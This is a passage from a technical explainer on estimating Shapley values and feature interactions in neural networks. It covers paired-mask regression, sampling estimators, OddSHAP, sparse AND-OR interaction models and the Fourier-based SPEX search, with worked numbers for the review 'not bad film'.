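In the review, the mask that leaves only "not" visible gives an estimate of −1 for the weight of "not". Its complement, "bad film", scores −4, so "not" would have to add 7 to reach the total of 3. The best compromise is the average of −1 and 7, which is 3. The corresponding estimates for "bad" are −3 and 4, which average 0.5. The weights must sum to 3, so "film" gets −0.5. These weights are quite close to the Shapley values of 2.67, 0.17 and 0.17, with a total squared error of 0.67. The other two ways to choose two complementary pairs give the same total error. For the 12 ways to choose four masks that don't form two pairs, the total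 squared error averages 10.7.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works. We can split any set function into an odd part, which changes sign when we switch to the complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}$$

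Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. In Shapley's formula, the outputs for a mask and its complement have coefficients of the same size and opposite signs. For "not", for example, the coefficient of v(n) is 1/3 and that of v(bf) is −1/3, so anything the two outputs have in common cancels. If the sample consists of complementary pairs, the regression splits into separate fits for the odd and even parts, so errors in the even part can't affect the Shapley values.

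Pairwise interactions account for much of what cancels. If the full review scored 1 instead of 3, the three-word interaction would be zero, and any two complementary pairs of masks would give the exact Shapley values. More generally, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved that with paired masks, fitting only single features gives exactly the same Shapley value estimates as also fitting every pair. With 100 features, we therefore get the same estimates without fitting the 4,950 pair columns.

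This shortcut doesn't give us the pair weights. In the Shapley interaction index (SII) of a pair, the outputs for a mask and its complement have coefficients with the same sign, so the index depends entirely on the even part. We still have to include the pairs to explain interactions.

Pairing also has a drawback, because half the masks are no longer independent draws. For DistilBERT, classifying review excerpts of 14 words, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco found an average squared error of 0.00010 with paired masks, compared with 0.000053 for an order-two fit with unpaired masks. For most of the other models in their tests, pairing helped the order-two fit or made little difference.

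### Penalties on the weights

If there are more unknowns than masked inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit the outputs perfectly. To choose among them, we add a penalty for large weights to the squared error. The L1, or lasso, penalty is α times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, where α is a number we choose. The ridge penalty is α times the sum of the squared weights.

When the columns don't overlap, the L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest weights to zero. The ridge penalty shrinks every weight by the same percentage. For example, an L1 penalty might turn weights of 7 and 0.3 into 6.5 and 0, while a ridge penalty might turn them into 6.3 and 0.27.

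L1 is the better choice if we expect only a few important interactions, which it can often find with fewer masks than unknowns. Ridge suits a network with many small effects. If the sampled masks usually show or hide two subsets together, the data barely separate their effects. Ridge then divides the combined effect between the two subsets, while L1 tends to assign most of it to one of them, and which one may change with a new sample.

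Both penalties bias the weights towards zero. If we keep α fixed, the bias remains even after we run the network on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. Tsai and colleagues used an L1 penalty with α = 0.001 for film reviews and α = 0.000001 for a table of bank customers.

### Omitted orders and how to measure the error

If we leave out the higher-order interactions, sampling more masks won't make the fitted weights match the Harsanyi interactions, such as 7 for "not" and 6 for "bad".

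The omitted interactions also act as noise when we fit the weights to a sample. If we run every masked input, the effects that the fit can't represent balance out so that the fitted weights are exactly the Faith-Shap values. In a small sample, these effects balance out only partly, and the rest ends up in the fitted weights. This is how "film" got a weight of 7 from two masks.

Some methods assume that the weights of higher-order interactions are zero. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested one such method, which uses a fixed set of masks and ignores all interactions of order five and above. On a tree-based classifier of breast tumours with 30 features, its average squared error was less than a sixth of their own method's. On DistilBERT, its error was about 35 times as large as theirs. They conclude that high-order interactions are mostly negligible in tree-based models but not in deep networks.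 A method that does well on tabular data may therefore do badly on text.

We need the exact weights to measure the error of an estimate, so researchers usually choose inputs small enough to run every mask. This takes 16,384 runs for 14 words and 65,536 for 16 image patches. They report the mean squared error of the weights, or the precision at ten, which is the share of the ten largest true interactions that also appear among the ten largest estimates. For tree-based models, some algorithms compute exact Shapley values even with 100 features. For a neural network with 100 features, we have no exact weights to compare with, so we can only test how well the estimated weights predict the output on new masks and check whether a second sample gives similar weights.

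### Averaging instead of fitting

Most interaction indices are averages of discrete derivatives, so we can also estimate them without a regression, by averaging over a random sample. Fumagalli and colleagues describe three ways to do this for SII.

Permutation sampling puts the features in a random order. For each pair of neighbours in this order, it measures their joint effect with all the earlier features visible and all the later ones masked. With 15 words, one order requires 28 runs besides v(∅) and v(N), and gives one measurement for each of the 14 neighbouring pairs and none for the other 91 pairs.

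SHAP-IQ uses every output for every interaction. In the definition of SII, each output v(T) has some coefficient ω_S(T), which may be positive or negative. If we draw masks T₁, …, T_m from a distribution p, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{SII}}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\omega_S(T_k)}{p(T_k)}\, v(T_k)$$

SHAP-IQ's estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a network only adds up the effects of single words. A regression with a column for each pair of words fits the network's outputs perfectly and gives every pair a weight of zero, as long as the masks are varied enough to determine all the weights. SHAP-IQ instead adds and subtracts large numbers that cancel only over many sampled masks.

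SVARM-IQ reduces this noise by averaging the outputs within groups of masks. For each interaction, it groups the masks by how many features are visible and by which members of the interaction are visible. It then combines the group averages with the correct coefficients, so it no longer matters if one group is overrepresented in the sample.

Thies and colleagues derived bounds on the noise of the SHAP-IQ type of average. They assume that we draw every number of visible features equally often. For SII, the variance of the estimate is then at most of the order

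$$\frac{\max_T |v(T)|^2}{m}\times\begin{cases}\log n & \text{for single features}\\ n^{s-1} & \text{for interactions of order } s \ge 2\end{cases}$$

and they give matching lower bounds. The variance for pairs therefore grows in proportion to n, and for triples in proportion to n². Going from 20 to 100 features, we need about five times as many masks to estimate a pair equally well, and about 25 times as many for a triple.

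A few rare masks cause much of this growth. With 100 features, the mask that hides exactly the two features of a given pair comes up about once in 500,000 draws. When it does, the formula multiplies the network's output for that mask by 5,050. Most samples miss this mask, which shifts their estimates in one direction, and a sample that includes it can give an estimate that is far off in the other.

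Thies and colleagues apply the average only to the errors of a fitted tree-based model, as a correction. The errors are smaller than the outputs, so the correction is less noisy than a direct estimate would be. They still recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. The bounds don't apply to permutation sampling or SVARM-IQ.

### Early comparisons

Tsai and colleagues compared regression with permutation sampling in 2022. They explained BERT's predictions for 50 film reviews of 15 words each, up to order two, and counted the runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair weights below 0.001. Regression with an L1 penalty needed about 887 runs for Faith-Shap. Permutation sampling needed about 2,781 for the Shapley-Taylor index and 3,960 for SII. For a tree-based model with 17 features, trained on the bank customer data, Faith-Shap needed about 894 runs, the Shapley-Taylor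 index 7,368 and SII 10,422.

Regression does better in this test, but the test changes both the index and the estimator, so Faith-Shap may just be easier to estimate than the other two indices. Fumagalli and colleagues' 2024 KernelSHAP-IQ benchmarks removed this ambiguity by using regression and averaging to estimate the same index, SII. The models included DistilBERT, two image classifiers and three models for tabular data, with 8 to 16 features each.

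Regression estimated pair weights clearly better than all three averaging methods for two of the tabular models, which predict bike rentals and house prices. For DistilBERT, SVARM-IQ did about as well as KernelSHAP-IQ on pairs and worse on triples. The shortcut that fits all orders in a single regression converges to the wrong pair weights. It still often did well with few masks, particularly when there were many features, because a small permanent bias can cause less error than a lot of noise.

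### Better Shapley values from fitting interactions

Interaction columns are useful even if we only want one number per feature. They don't change the Shapley values when we run the network on all the masked inputs, but in a sample they account for effects that would otherwise distort the single weights. PolySHAP estimates Shapley values by including interaction columns in the fit and then applying the equal-shares rule to the fitted weights.

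Fumagalli, Witter and Musco tested it on 15 prediction tasks, with 30 inputs per task and up to 20,000 masks per input. The table shows the average squared error of the estimated Shapley values for five of the tasks, using paired masks. Since pairing already accounts for order two, the first real gain comes from order three.

| Model and number of features | Single features only | Up to order three | Reduction |
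|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, house prices (8) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 138 times |
| Random forest, census data (14) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 63 times |
| Random forest, real estate (15) | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,900 times |
| Vision transformer, images (9) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 times |
| DistilBERT, film reviews (14) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 times |

The gains are very large for the random forests and small for the two neural networks, which fits the finding that deep networks have more high-order interactions. Extra columns can also increase the error. With unpaired masks, going from order three to order four raised DistilBERT's error from 0.000065 to 0.0035, which is more than 20 times the error with single features alone. At order four, 14 words have 1,470 unknown weights, probably too many for the number of masks. With 60 or more features, the fit could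 include only a small selection of triples, and the improvement was modest.

OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built on the odd part, selects its columns instead of including every subset of a given order. It uses Fourier terms as columns because the usual column, an AND of several features, has both an odd and an even part. The Fourier term for a subset T is +1 if an even number of the features in T are visible and −1 if an odd number are. Switching to the complementary mask flips the term's sign if T has an odd number of features and leaves it unchanged otherwise. We can therefore drop every term of even order without affecting the Shapley values. This also proves a pattern that Fumagalli, Witter and Musco had observed but only conjectured: with paired masks, order four adds nothing to order three, order six adds nothing to order five, and so on.

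There are still too many terms of odd order to include them all, since 100 features give 161,700 terms of order three alone. OddSHAP first fits a tree-based model to the sampled outputs and uses it to pick the largest terms of odd order. It then runs a regression on the single features and the selected terms, with about one unknown for every ten masks. The regression has half as many rows as masks, because it combines each complementary pair into one row whose value is half the difference between the two outputs.

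Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight models, with about 100 masks per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, followed by a method that corrects the predictions of a tree-based model, with 2.6. But the runner-up was more accurate on both neural networks. On DistilBERT, the runner-up's average squared error was 0.000031, compared with 0.000046 for OddSHAP and 0.000077 for a regression with single features only. The other six models were tree-based, which may favour OddSHAP because it selects its terms with a tree-based model.

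With 10,000 masks, OddSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times lower than the single-feature regression's on the seven models reported. For DistilBERT, 10,000 masks are more than half of the 16,384 possible masks, so this result is weak evidence about longer texts. Increasing the number of selected terms reduced the error at first, but beyond a certain point the regression began to overfit the sample and the error rose again.

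## Sparse models of AND and OR interactions

AND terms are an awkward way to describe repetition. In our earlier example, where "awful", "terrible" or both together lower a review's score by 3, the Harsanyi decomposition needs three terms. A single OR term, which counts whenever at least one of the two words is present, could replace them. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University adds OR terms to the decomposition and looks for the mixture of AND and OR terms with the smallest weights. Unlike the Shapley-style indices, this method doesn't limit the order in advance. The group argues that a few dozen terms are enough for most trained networks, and that we can regard these terms as the network's basic patterns of inference.

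### OR weights

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, define the OR weight of a non-empty subset S as

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L)$$

For a single feature, this is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the amount by which the output falls when we mask that feature and leave all the others in place. The AND weight of a single feature instead measures the change from the fully masked input. To recover an output from the OR weights, we start with v(∅) and add the weight of every subset that has at least one unmasked feature:

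$$v(T) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{S \cap T \neq \varnothing} I_{\text{or}}(S)$$

Lou and colleagues explain the formula by reversing the roles of masked and unmasked features. Suppose we start from the full input and compute ordinary AND weights for masking features instead of unmasking them. Each weight J(S) then applies when all the features in S are masked. A term that applies in the opposite case, when at least one of them is unmasked, needs the weight −J(S), which explains the minus sign in the formula.

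*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes the sign in its proof but omits it from its description of the fitting procedure. Without the sign, the term for "awful or terrible" would raise the score by 3 instead of lowering it.

OR weights are unique in the same sense as AND weights, and they can describe any set function exactly. They don't always give a shorter description, though. For "not bad film", the OR weights are 7 for "not", 4 for "bad", 1 for "film", −8 for "not or bad", −2 for "not or film", −1 for "bad or film" and 2 for all three words. Their absolute values add up to 25, while those of the AND weights add up to 13. OR terms suit repetition and AND terms suit negation, and a real review may contain both.

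### Choosing the split

Li and Zhang use both kinds of term by splitting every output into two parts, v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S). They apply the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second. Both formulas are exact, so the two sets of weights together reproduce the network's outputs for any such split.

This freedom lets us look for a short explanation. Li and Zhang write the two parts as v(S)/2 + p(S) and v(S)/2 − p(S), with one adjustable number p(S) for each masked input, and choose these numbers to minimise

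$$\sum_{S} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|$$

This is the same sum as in the L1 penalty. If p starts at zero, each part contains half of every output. The table shows how the sum falls in the two-word example.

| Split | awful | terrible | awful AND terrible | awful OR terrible | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything in the AND part | −3 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| half in each part | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 6 |
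| everything in the OR part | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

No split can bring the sum below 3, because every term is active when all the features are unmasked, and the weights must then add up to the total change of −3. The saving grows quickly with the number of features. For the earlier rule that recognises sky from any one of ten blue patches, one OR term replaces 1,023 AND terms.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give an example that mixes both kinds of pattern:

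$$f = x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + (x_4 \text{ or } x_5)$$

This function has four terms when written with an OR term and six when written with AND terms alone, because "x₄ or x₅" then becomes x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅.

In practice, the method also allows a small error in each output. Suppose that "awful" and "terrible" together score −3.05 instead of −3. An exact explanation would need a second term with a weight of −0.05, which adds nothing useful. Li and Zhang suggest allowing an error of up to 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅). *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2%.

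### Many equally short explanations

Unlike Harsanyi weights, the weights of a mixed explanation are not unique. In the "not bad film" review, for example, at least two explanations reach the smallest possible sum of absolute weights, which is 11.

| Explanation | not | bad | not AND bad | not OR bad | bad AND film | all three (AND) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND terms only | −1 | −3 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 13 |
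| first mixture | 0 | −2 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 11 |
| second mixture | 2 | 0 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 11 |

All three rows reproduce the eight scores exactly with five terms. But "not" has no separate effect in the first mixture and a positive effect in the second, although the network's score falls by 1 when we unmask "not" alone. Any weighted average of the two mixtures also has a sum of 11, so there are infinitely many solutions that are equally good under the objective.

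The same thing happens in real networks. Chen and colleagues ran the fit twice on BERT, with the same sentence but different starting values for the split. The 100 largest interactions from each run had an overlap of only 21%, which they attribute to local minima. However, the objective is convex because it is a sum of absolute values of linear functions, so every local minimum is also a global one. The two runs must therefore have reached different solutions that are equally good, or stopped before reaching a minimum.

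Chen and colleagues conclude that "sparsity is not enough". They therefore fit the interactions for two or more networks together and prefer those that the networks share. This narrows the choice of explanations, but the explanation of one network then depends partly on which other networks we compare it with. A single fit can show that a short explanation exists, but we should be cautious about interpreting the weight it gives to a particular term.

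### How many terms trained networks need

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted the important terms in three kinds of network. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 pictures, one from each ImageNet category. They tested language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 sentences about subjects such as public health and monetary policy. They also tested PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes, on 100 motorbike shapes.

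With ten features per picture or sentence, there are 1,024 AND weights and 1,024 OR weights, or 2,048 candidates in all. A few are duplicates, since an AND over one feature is the same as an OR over it. A motorbike has nine features, which gives 1,024 candidates.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to the outputs for all the masked inputs, with an error tolerance of 2% of the average difference between v(N) and v(∅). They counted an interaction as salient if its absolute weight exceeded that same amount. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, and it stayed fairly stable as the models got larger.

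To test how well a short explanation predicts the outputs, they kept only the 100 largest interactions for each input and added a constant to correct the average error. The predictions had an R² of 0.997, plus or minus 0.002 across models, which means they accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the outputs. If the outputs for the masked inputs have a standard deviation of 2, the typical error would be about 0.11.

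This is a very close fit, but the test used 100 interactions, more than the average number of salient interactions for any of the models, which was at most 79.1. The R² also pools errors across inputs, so inputs whose outputs vary a lot count more than inputs whose outputs hardly change.

In other work by the group, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues give a somewhat different count, typically 50 to 150 interactions per input. These counts depend on the cutoff below which an interaction is considered negligible. The August study compares each weight with the average change in output, while some earlier papers compare it with the largest weight for the same input. With the second method, one very large interaction can push many others below the cutoff.

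### A proof of sparsity under three assumptions

Ren, Gao and colleagues tried to explain why the number of large interactions should be small. Their theorem is about AND weights, without any OR terms, and relies on the average output at each level of masking. Let ū_m be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all the masked inputs with m unmasked features. They make three assumptions:

- **Limited order.** All interactions of more than M features are zero.
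- **Monotonicity.** The average output never falls as we unmask more features.
- **Slow decline under masking.** If we go from m unmasked features to a smaller number m′, the average output keeps at least a fraction (m′/m)^p of its value, for some positive number p.

The number p limits how much the network's average score can fall when features are masked. Masking half the features can remove at most half of the average score if p is 1, and at most three quarters if p is 2. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ren, Gao and colleagues report average values of p from 1.11 to 1.18 for three language models, so masking half the features leaves at least 44% to 46% of the average score.

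To see how these averages constrain the interactions, let A_k be the sum of all the interactions of order k. If we choose m of the n features at random, the probability that they include a particular group of k features is $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The average output is therefore

$$\bar u_m = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, A_k$$

These equations link the n averages to the n sums A₁, …, A_n. Under the assumption of slow decline, the average score with m unmasked features is at most m^p times ū₁, the average with one. Ren, Gao and colleagues use this to show that each A_k grows no faster than about n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction they also bound.

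A small sum doesn't guarantee a small number of interactions, because large positive and negative weights may cancel. Ren, Gao and colleagues therefore introduce a cancellation ratio, η_k, which is the sum of the order-k weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 or −1 if all the weights have the same sign, and 0 if they cancel completely. The total absolute weight of order k is |A_k|/|η_k|. If every salient interaction has an absolute weight of at least τ, their number R_k can't exceed this total divided by τ:

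$$R_k \le \frac{|A_k|}{\tau\,|\eta_k|} = \frac{\bar u_1}{\tau\,|\eta_k|}\,\bigl|\lambda_k n^{p+\delta} + \text{lower powers of } n\bigr|$$

Here λ_k is between −1 and 1. The number of possible groups of order k grows roughly like n^k. If p + δ is smaller than k and cancellation isn't too strong, a bound that grows like n^(p+δ) therefore rules out almost all of them for large n.

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the assumptions on 1,000 sentences, using ten words in each as features. They set τ to 5% of the largest interaction.

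| Language model | Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | Salient interactions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

A small network trained on a table of television news data had 54.4 salient interactions and a bound of 229.1. The bounds are several times higher than the actual counts, but they still show that most of the 1,024 candidates are not salient. The limit on the order contributes little here, because Ren, Gao and colleagues set M to 9, which excludes only the interaction of all ten words.

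Monotonicity is plausible for most inputs, since a network should usually become more confident in the right answer as it receives more of the input. It fails for "not bad film". The average score is 0 with no words, −1.33 with one, −1 with two and 3 with all three, so the first word usually moves the network towards the wrong answer. The sentences that violated monotonicity in the experiment had more salient interactions than the others, but still only 43 to 80 on average. Sparsity therefore doesn't require monotonicity, though the two do seem to be correlated.

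### Where the proof doesn't apply

A function with many large interactions must violate at least one of the assumptions or involve heavy cancellation. Ren, Gao and colleagues discuss several such functions, including three we have already seen. Random noise and an OR of many features both violate the limit on the order, and parity violates monotonicity because its average output goes up and down.

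Periodic functions violate both assumptions. For example, suppose the output is the sine of a sum, and each unmasked feature adds 90 degrees to the angle. As we unmask more features, the output is 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. With ten features, the AND weight of all ten together is −32, although the output always stays between −1 and 1.

Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than the network's architecture. If so, sparse explanations for film reviews and photographs give little reason to expect sparse explanations for arithmetic or code checking.

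### Monotonicity, smoothness and cancellation

The August 2026 study replaces the three assumptions with two and extends the argument to OR terms. It keeps monotonicity, and adds a smoothness condition on the average output. Writing v̄_i for the average with i unmasked features, the condition is

$$\left|\bar v_{i+2} - 2\bar v_{i+1} + \bar v_i\right| \le \frac{C}{n}$$

The expression on the left is the change in the average gain from one feature to the next. If the fourth unmasked feature raises the average by 0.10 and the fifth raises it by 0.13, the change is 0.03. The constant C limits how large these changes may be. The number p and the explicit limit on the order no longer appear.

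Zhang and colleagues fix the scale so that v(∅) is 0 and the full output is below 1. For any curve of averages, they compute M, which in this version is a total weight rather than a maximum order. It is the smallest possible sum of |A_k|, over all orders and both kinds of term, that matches the curve within the tolerance ε. Their bound on the number of salient interactions is

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

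The cancellation ratio η now covers all orders together. We add up the weights for each order and kind of term and take the absolute value of each total. We then add these values and divide by the sum of all the absolute weights. In the AND explanation of "not bad film", the single words total −4, the pairs total 5 and the three-word interaction is 2. The absolute weights total 13, so η is (4 + 5 + 2)/13, or 0.85.

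To find typical values of M, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 monotone, smooth curves at random for each combination of n, C and ε, and reported the value that 95% of the curves didn't exceed. The result therefore rests partly on a theorem and partly on a simulation. The random curves may not resemble those of real networks, although they also found that most inputs to their networks satisfied both conditions.

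Neither condition is necessary for a sparse explanation. If the output is 1 when all ten features are unmasked and 0 otherwise, a single AND term explains it perfectly. But the average output stays at 0 until the last feature is unmasked and then jumps to 1, which violates the smoothness condition unless C is at least 10. An OR over all ten features violates it for the same reason, except that the jump comes when the first feature is unmasked.

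More importantly, the two conditions can't establish sparsity without the cancellation ratio. Suppose a network satisfies both, and we change its outputs on the masked inputs with exactly five unmasked features, raising a random half by 0.3 and lowering the rest by 0.3. The average would stay the same, so both conditions would still hold. Similar changes for the other numbers of unmasked features would fill the table with irregularities without changing the averages. A typical AND weight for five features would then change by about 1.7. Only a fall in η would show that the explanation had become much longer.

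How informative the bound is therefore depends on η. Suppose M is 1, which is about the least it can be if the output rises by 1, and ε is 0.02. When η is 0.376, its average for the language models, the bound is 133 interactions. When η is 0.1, the bound is 500, and when η is 0.01, it is 5,000, which is more than the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues found that η exceeded 0.1 for over 96.6% of the language-model inputs. For the image classifiers, η averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 for 86.9% of the inputs.

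These measurements make the explanation believable, but we can compute η only after finding all the weights, and by then we could count the large ones directly. So we can't use the bound to predict the number of salient interactions from properties that are easier to measure. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't derived the distribution of η theoretically, so the theory doesn't yet explain why cancellation is moderate.

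Cancellation is also strongest among interactions of four or more features, which make up most of the possible interactions. With ten features, for example, 848 of the 1,023 non-empty subsets have at least four members. Li and colleagues report that about half of these interactions are positive and half are negative, so their effects largely offset each other. They treat these interactions as noise, which may be right, but proving sparsity also requires explaining why most of them are small.

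### Testing the evidence

As we saw earlier, the complete set of AND weights would match even outputs set by dice rolls, and adding OR weights doesn't change that. Chen and colleagues note that the match holds even for a random split. The match between the explanation and the network is therefore not evidence that the explanation is faithful, though the group often presents it as such.

Allowing a small error doesn't change this. Chen and colleagues removed the error term and checked that their interactions alone still matched BERT's outputs. A close match was guaranteed, because the fitting procedure had already limited the error term to 2% of the total change in output. The check can reveal a bug in the program, but it can't show whether BERT uses the patterns in the explanation.

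The R² of 0.997 is more informative because it comes from only 100 terms, which can't match every possible table. If we replaced the 1,024 outputs with independent random numbers and described them with the 100 largest of their 1,024 Fourier terms (the odd-or-even terms that OddSHAP uses), R² would be about 0.43. This comparison is rough because AND and OR terms behave differently from Fourier terms, but it shows that choosing the largest terms can't account for a value of 0.997.

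Still, this R² measures compression, not prediction, because the researchers used every masked input to find the weights and had none left for a test. With ten features, they could have fitted the weights to half of the masked inputs and predicted the network's outputs on the other half. Accurate predictions would have been stronger evidence that the terms capture regularities in the network.

The low term counts reflect something about trained networks, even though the fitting procedure looks for sparse explanations. Its L1 objective affects the number of terms and their weights, but it can't find a short explanation where none exists. A table of 1,024 random numbers almost always needs at least 1,024 terms, including the constant, for an exact match, however the table is split between AND and OR interactions. A 2% tolerance wouldn't reduce that number to anywhere near 79.

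These results may be less striking than Zhang and colleagues' phrase "symbolic patterns" implies. If a network simply added up the effects of ten features, its explanation would have ten terms and an R² of 1, and we wouldn't say that it had learned any logical rules. The lowest average in the August study, 10.2, is about one term per feature. A network whose interactions involved at most three of the ten features would need at most 175 AND terms, even if all of them were large. To judge how much the AND-OR model adds, we would need to compare its R² with those of models that use only single features, or only single features and pairs.

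The small number of features also limits the conclusion. A few terms do match the network on exponentially many inputs, but with ten features that means 1,024 masked versions of one sentence or picture, and the result may depend on which ten features the researchers chose. People can read only so many terms, so we need to know how quickly the number of terms grows with the length of the input.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful test by a different research group, at the University of California, Berkeley. It studied a tree-based model that diagnoses breast cancer and two versions of BERT, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions. Each input had about 20 features, and the researchers computed the AND weights from all the masked inputs, without OR terms or an L1 fit. For all three models, a few thousand weights brought R² close to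 1, and low-order weights were sufficient for nearly all the inputs.

This supports the idea of sparsity, since 20 features have more than a million possible interactions and a few thousand is well under 1% of them. But an explanation with thousands of terms is harder to read than one with dozens. Part of the increase may come from leaving out the OR terms and the L1 fit, not just from the number of features. Still, the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of features, so even a small share of them can be a very large number.

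Kang and colleagues report that the outputs of deep networks are also sparse when written as sums of Fourier terms. A single AND term over five features becomes 32 Fourier terms, counting the constant, and vice versa, so the two descriptions can suggest quite different basic patterns for the same network. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND-OR interactions are "not the only possible representation", and describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto a particular set of functions. The choice between AND and Fourier terms doesn't affect the maximum order, so if no AND term involves more than three features, no Fourier term does either.

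## Estimating interactions among hundreds of features

A film review of 500 words has 124,750 pairs of words, about 20.7 million triples and 2.6 billion groups of four. An L1 penalty lets us fit more weights than we have masked inputs, but the design matrix still needs a column for every candidate subset. With 20,000 masks and all subsets up to order three, the matrix has more than 400 billion entries. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that list every candidate subset are practical only up to about 20 features.

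If only a hundred or so subsets matter, we can search for them instead. About 8 trillion subsets of 1,000 features have five or fewer members, but 43 yes-or-no answers are in principle enough to identify one of them. The difficulty is choosing masks that let us get those answers from the network's outputs.

### The Fourier basis

The Fourier, or parity, terms we met with OddSHAP are well suited to this search. Every set function is a weighted sum of these terms, and the weight of the term for a subset T, its Fourier coefficient F(T), is an average of the outputs with signs attached:

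$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

For "not bad film", the eight scores give the following coefficients.

| Subset | Fourier coefficient | Share of the variance | Harsanyi interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | | 0 |
| not | −1.25 | 32.9% | −1 |
| bad | 0 | 0% | −3 |
| film | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| not, bad | 1.75 | 64.5% | 6 |
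| not, film | 0.25 | 1.3% | 0 |
| bad, film | 0 | 0% | −1 |
| not, bad, film | −0.25 | 1.3% | 2 |

The squares of the coefficients, excluding the constant, add up to the variance of the outputs over all masks. The term for "not" and the term for the interaction between "not" and "bad" therefore account for 97% of that variance.

Fourier coefficients are harder to read than Harsanyi interactions, because a parity term never switches off. To convert them, we write the sign for one feature as 1 − 2x, where x is 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if it is masked. Multiplying out these factors turns each parity term into a sum of AND terms, which gives

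$$I(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T), \qquad F(T) = (-1)^{|T|} \sum_{S \supseteq T} \frac{I(S)}{2^{|S|}}$$

For "not" and "bad", the first formula gives 4 × (1.75 − 0.25) = 6. The other indices also have conversion formulas. The Banzhaf interaction index of S is (−2)^|S| F(S), which is 7 for this pair. If we delete all Fourier terms above order ℓ and convert the rest, we get Faith-Banzhaf. Deleting terms doesn't change the best weights for the remaining ones, because any two parity terms have the same sign on exactly half of the masks.

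Parity terms are also less sensitive to noise. Suppose again that each output has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ten features, a Fourier coefficient averages 1,024 outputs, so its error is about 0.003, whatever its order. The Harsanyi interaction of all ten features has an error of 3.2. Converting the Fourier coefficients to Harsanyi interactions multiplies the highest-order coefficient by 1,024, which raises its error to 3.2 again. Setting the small coefficients to zero before converting is what reduces the noise.

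An earlier algorithm from the same Berkeley group searches directly for large Harsanyi interactions. According to Zhang and colleagues, with n features and K important interactions, the computation it needs grows in proportion to nK log n, far less than listing every subset would take. But Kang and colleagues report that it fails in practice because the AND terms amplify noise, and they designed SPEX around Fourier terms instead.

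### How SPEX finds the important subsets

SPEX chooses masks so that sums of many Fourier coefficients can be computed from the network's outputs. It draws eight random groups of features and switches each group on or off. A feature is visible if an odd number of the groups that contain it are on. The 256 possible settings give 256 masks, and a Fourier transform of the network's outputs on these masks gives 256 sums. Each of the network's Fourier coefficients belongs to exactly one sum. The coefficients of two feature subsets are in the same sum if, for every group, both subsets contain an even number of its features or both contain an odd number.

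We can try this on the review with two groups, one containing "not" and "bad" and the other containing "film". There are four masks. The output is 0 when nothing is visible, 2 when only "not bad" is visible, 0 when only "film" is visible, and 3 when the whole review is visible. Transforming these four numbers gives the middle column below.

| Coefficients in the sum | Sum | Sum after flipping "not" |
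|---|---|---|
| constant; "not, bad" | 1.25 | −2.25 |
| "not"; "bad" | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| "film"; "not, bad, film" | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| "not, film"; "bad, film" | 0.25 | −0.25 |

For the last column, we flip "not" in every mask, hiding it where it was visible and revealing it where it was hidden. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose subset contains "not" and leaves the others alone. The second sum goes from −1.25 to 1.25, so the large coefficient in it must belong to "not" and not to "bad". The first sum changes in size as well as sign, which shows that it mixes at least two large coefficients. (With three words we've now used all eight masks and saved nothing. The saving comes with longer inputs.)

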